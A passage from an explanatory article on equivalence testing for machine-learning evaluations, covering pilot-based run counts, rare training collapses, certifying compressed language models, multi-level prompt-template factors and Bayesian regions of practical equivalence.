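| Task | Gap in points | 90 per cent interval | Within 1 point? | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| SST-2 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | No | Yes |
| RTE | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | No | No |

On SST-2 the interval extends 0.01 points past the one-point margin, so choosing a margin of 1.1 points after seeing the results would have reversed the conclusion.

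### Small pilots and rare failures

The formula needs a value for σ, which experimenters usually estimate from a pilot. The figure of 12 runs for the AUROC comparison rests on a pilot of two runs per method, and the plausible values of σ from those four runs give a recommended number anywhere from four to several thousand. Five runs per method narrow the range considerably, but the result is still misleading more often than not. Knopov and Shvai simulated the procedure on CIFAR-10 by drawing a pilot of five runs per method, putting its standard deviation into the formula, and running the test on the recommended number of new runs.

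| Source of σ | Equivalence shown, margin of 1.73 points | Average total runs | Equivalence shown, margin of 1 point | Average total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known from all 1,000 runs | 79 per cent | 24 | 80 per cent | 66 |
| Pilot's estimate | 66 per cent | 34 | 60 per cent | 77 |
| Upper bound from the pilot | 80 per cent | 50 | 78 per cent | 121 |

Two thirds of the pilots led to plans with too few runs. A variance estimated from a few runs is more often too low than too high, and ten pilot runs include none of the worst 5 per cent of seeds about 60 per cent of the time. The remedy in the last row uses an upper 80 per cent confidence bound on the variance, which for a pilot of this size is about 1.7 times the estimate. It restored most of the planned power but required about 50 per cent more runs. The pilot runs should not count towards the final test, because the number of final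 runs depends on them.

Rare failures are a more serious problem because they can make a test wrongly find two methods equivalent. Suppose a new training method matches the old one except that one run in 20 collapses and scores 60 points lower. Its true average is then three points worse, well outside a two-point margin. But 77 per cent of five-run experiments contain no collapse, and in those the two methods look the same. With one point of ordinary noise, an equivalence test on five runs per method would wrongly declare the methods equivalent more than half the time, when it should do so at most 5 per cent of the time. Knopov and Shvai advise inspecting the individual scores and estimating the failure rate separately. Five runs without a collapse are too few to estimate this rate well, since they are compatible with a rate as high as 45 per cent.

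### Compressed language models

Developers often release compressed versions of language models, which store the model's numbers with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and say that the loss of accuracy is negligible. The original and compressed models already exist, so no training has to be repeated, and the strength of the evidence depends on the number of test items. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims from research papers, model pages and vendors' documentation. None came with a margin set in advance or with published item-by-item answers for the tasks in question.

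The number of items needed depends on how often the two models disagree. If both models answer the same items, each item contributes a difference of +1 when only the first model is right, −1 when only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. When the two accuracies are equal, the variance of these differences is simply the share of items on which exactly one model is right, called the discordance rate p_d. The number of items is therefore

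n = p_d × (z₁ + z₂)² / δ².

The formula doesn't include the benchmark's difficulty. In 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected from public records, compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 14.0 per cent of items in MMLU but only 4.8 per cent in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the models scored lower. A test on GPQA therefore needs about a third as many items as one on MMLU.

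Singh sets z₂ to 0.84 and says the resulting counts give 80 per cent power. But 0.84 allows for failure on only one side, and two equal models can fail on either, so the true power is about 60 per cent. The last column uses 1.28, as in Knopov and Shvai's formula. All the counts assume a margin of two points and typical discordance.

| Benchmark | Discordance rate | Singh's count | Count for 80 per cent power |
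|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.140 | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.077 | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.048 | 749 | 1,040 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.034 | 519 | 720 |

Without pairing, the MMLU requirement would be about 3.6 times as large. As with runs, these counts apply when the true difference is zero, and they grow without limit as it approaches the margin.

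Most published comparisons establish neither that a difference exists nor that it is negligible. In Singh's 1,398 comparisons from an archive of older models compressed by volunteers, the compressed model was demonstrably within two points of the original in 4.9 per cent and significantly different from it in 26.5 per cent, which left 69 per cent undecided. Among 309 newer comparisons from one vendor, 78 per cent were undecided. The totals imply that in 11 comparisons the compressed model was both significantly different from the original and demonstrably within two points of it.

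Two models with the same accuracy can also get different items right. Accuracy was exactly equal in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, and this happened in 128 of them. In one extreme case, the compressed model lost 17 per cent of the items and gained a different 17 per cent. An equivalence test on accuracy would correctly find no difference in the average, so a developer whose software relies on particular answers staying the same needs to set a margin for the discordance rate as well.

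The test also applies only to the two models compared. Singh compressed models with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which each use a small sample of text to decide how to round the model's numbers. Changing only that sample reversed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, one model averaged 74.3 per cent with GPTQ and 73.7 with AWQ over five samples. The two versions disagreed on 17.7 per cent of the problems, so showing that they are equivalent within two points would need about 3,800 problems. A test over items is enough for a developer choosing one released file, but a claim that the two compression methods are equivalent also needs repeated compressions, just as a claim about a training recipe needs several seeds.

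### Factors with several options

For a factor with more than two levels, the strictest meaning of "negligible" is that no two levels differ by as much as the margin. The analyst runs the equivalence test on every pair and accepts the claim only if all of them pass. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because if the claim is false, at least one pair truly differs by the margin or more, and that pair has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Knopov and Shvai note that a correction is necessary when a report gives a separate verdict on each pair.

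The table applies this to the three templates, with three runs per cell. Each figure is the second-named template's lead over the first, followed by its 90 per cent interval.

| Pair | Averaged over both example settings | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 (−0.03 to 2.03) | 1 (−0.5 to 2.5) |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 (−0.5 to 1.5) | −1 (−2.5 to 0.5) |
| 2 and 3 | −0.5 (−1.5 to 0.5) | −2 (−3.5 to −0.5) |

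On average, two of the three pairs pass and one narrowly fails, so the team can't call the choice of template negligible. The second column matters more, because the team will probably use five examples. No pair passes in that column, not even templates 2 and 3, which are equivalent on average. If template 3 truly trails template 2 by the observed two points, the team can't show that the gap is negligible, however many runs it does.

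Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, applied the test to a factor with many levels. Forty-seven people rated how closely ten language models' answers to 62 questions matched expert answers, and the researchers converted the ratings to a deviation from 0 to 100 per cent. Eight of the models had deviations between 77.6 and 80.5 per cent. All 28 pairs of these models passed the test with a margin of five percentage points, and 24 passed with a margin of three.

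This result has two weaknesses. Aledhari and colleagues say they fixed the five-point margin in advance, but they justify it by comparing it with the 30-to-48-point gap between the eight models and the best two in the same data. Also, a difference that is small next to that gap can still matter to someone choosing among the eight. The margin is at least close to the one in the loudspeaker study, since five points here correspond to 0.2 on the five-point rating scale.

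They also say that they compared each pair as if the two models had answered different questions. Their published confidence intervals imply that the widest gap, 2.9 points, would then have a 90 per cent interval from about −0.8 to 6.6, which extends past the five-point margin. But the models' scores on the same questions had an average correlation of 0.90, and a paired test that accounted for this would lower the upper end to about 4.2. The conclusion is therefore plausible, although the test described in the paper doesn't seem to support it.

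Eight levels give 28 pairs and 16 give 120, so the chance that every pair passes falls as the number of levels grows. Campbell and Lakens have proposed a single test of whether the whole factor's share of the variance is below a bound. The null hypothesis is that the true partial eta squared is at or above the bound. The analyst rejects it if an F as small as the observed one or smaller would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when the effect is exactly at the bound.

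To use this test, the prompt team has to convert its two-point margin into a variance share. If the true averages of three templates span two points, their variance is smallest when one average is halfway between the other two. That variance is 2/3, and with a noise variance of 1, partial eta squared is 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.40. With an effect of that size, an F of 1.5 or less would occur about 3 per cent of the time, so the test passes, although the pairwise test on templates 1 and 2 narrowly failed.

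The variance-share test conveniently gives a single verdict, but that verdict depends on how the margin in points is converted to a share of variance. If the noise were 1.3 points, a partial eta squared of 0.40 would allow a gap of 2.6 points. The bound must also shrink as levels are added, because with 16 templates a share of 0.40 would allow two of them to be 4.6 points apart. Conventional thresholds are even worse bounds. With 30 runs per cell, the templates' partial eta squared would be 0.147, so the team could not show that the effect was below Cohen's "large" threshold of 0.14, even though the widest gap would be one point, well inside the margin. A team that knows its margin in points should therefore test the pairwise differences. The variance-share test suits factors with many levels, or scores in units that have no natural margin.

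### The region of practical equivalence

A Bayesian analysis can estimate the probability that a difference is negligible. In *Time for a change* (2017), Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and Zaffalon compared classifiers using a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences between −δ and δ. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the scores. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives the probability that the true difference lies inside the region, above it or below it.

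If the prior treats all gaps between templates 1 and 2 as equally plausible, the three runs per cell give a 94.5 per cent probability that the gap is within two points in either direction. The probability that template 2 is better by more than two points is 5.4 per cent, and the probability that it is worse by more than two points is close to zero. The 5.4 per cent matches the p-value of 0.054 from the second one-sided test, so with this prior the Bayesian calculation and the one-sided tests give nearly the same result.

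The Bayesian result is easier to use because it gives the probability that the difference is negligible, which a p-value doesn't. It also provides a number where the verdict would otherwise be only "undecided". A team for which a wrong choice would do little harm might reasonably act on a probability of 94.5 per cent, while a team with more at stake would collect more data.

The main objection is that the conclusion can come from the prior rather than the data. Suppose the team had started from a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point, because templates rarely differ by much. The same 18 runs would then give a probability of about 99 per cent, and the increase would come entirely from the team's expectations. Knopov and Shvai also object that the method, unlike the two one-sided tests, doesn't guarantee a limit on how often it wrongly declares equivalence, and that it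 comes with no formula for the number of runs.

An analyst can answer the first objection by reporting the result under several priors, including the flat one. With 30 runs per cell and the same averages, the probability is above 99.9 per cent under both of the team's priors, so the choice of prior makes no practical difference.
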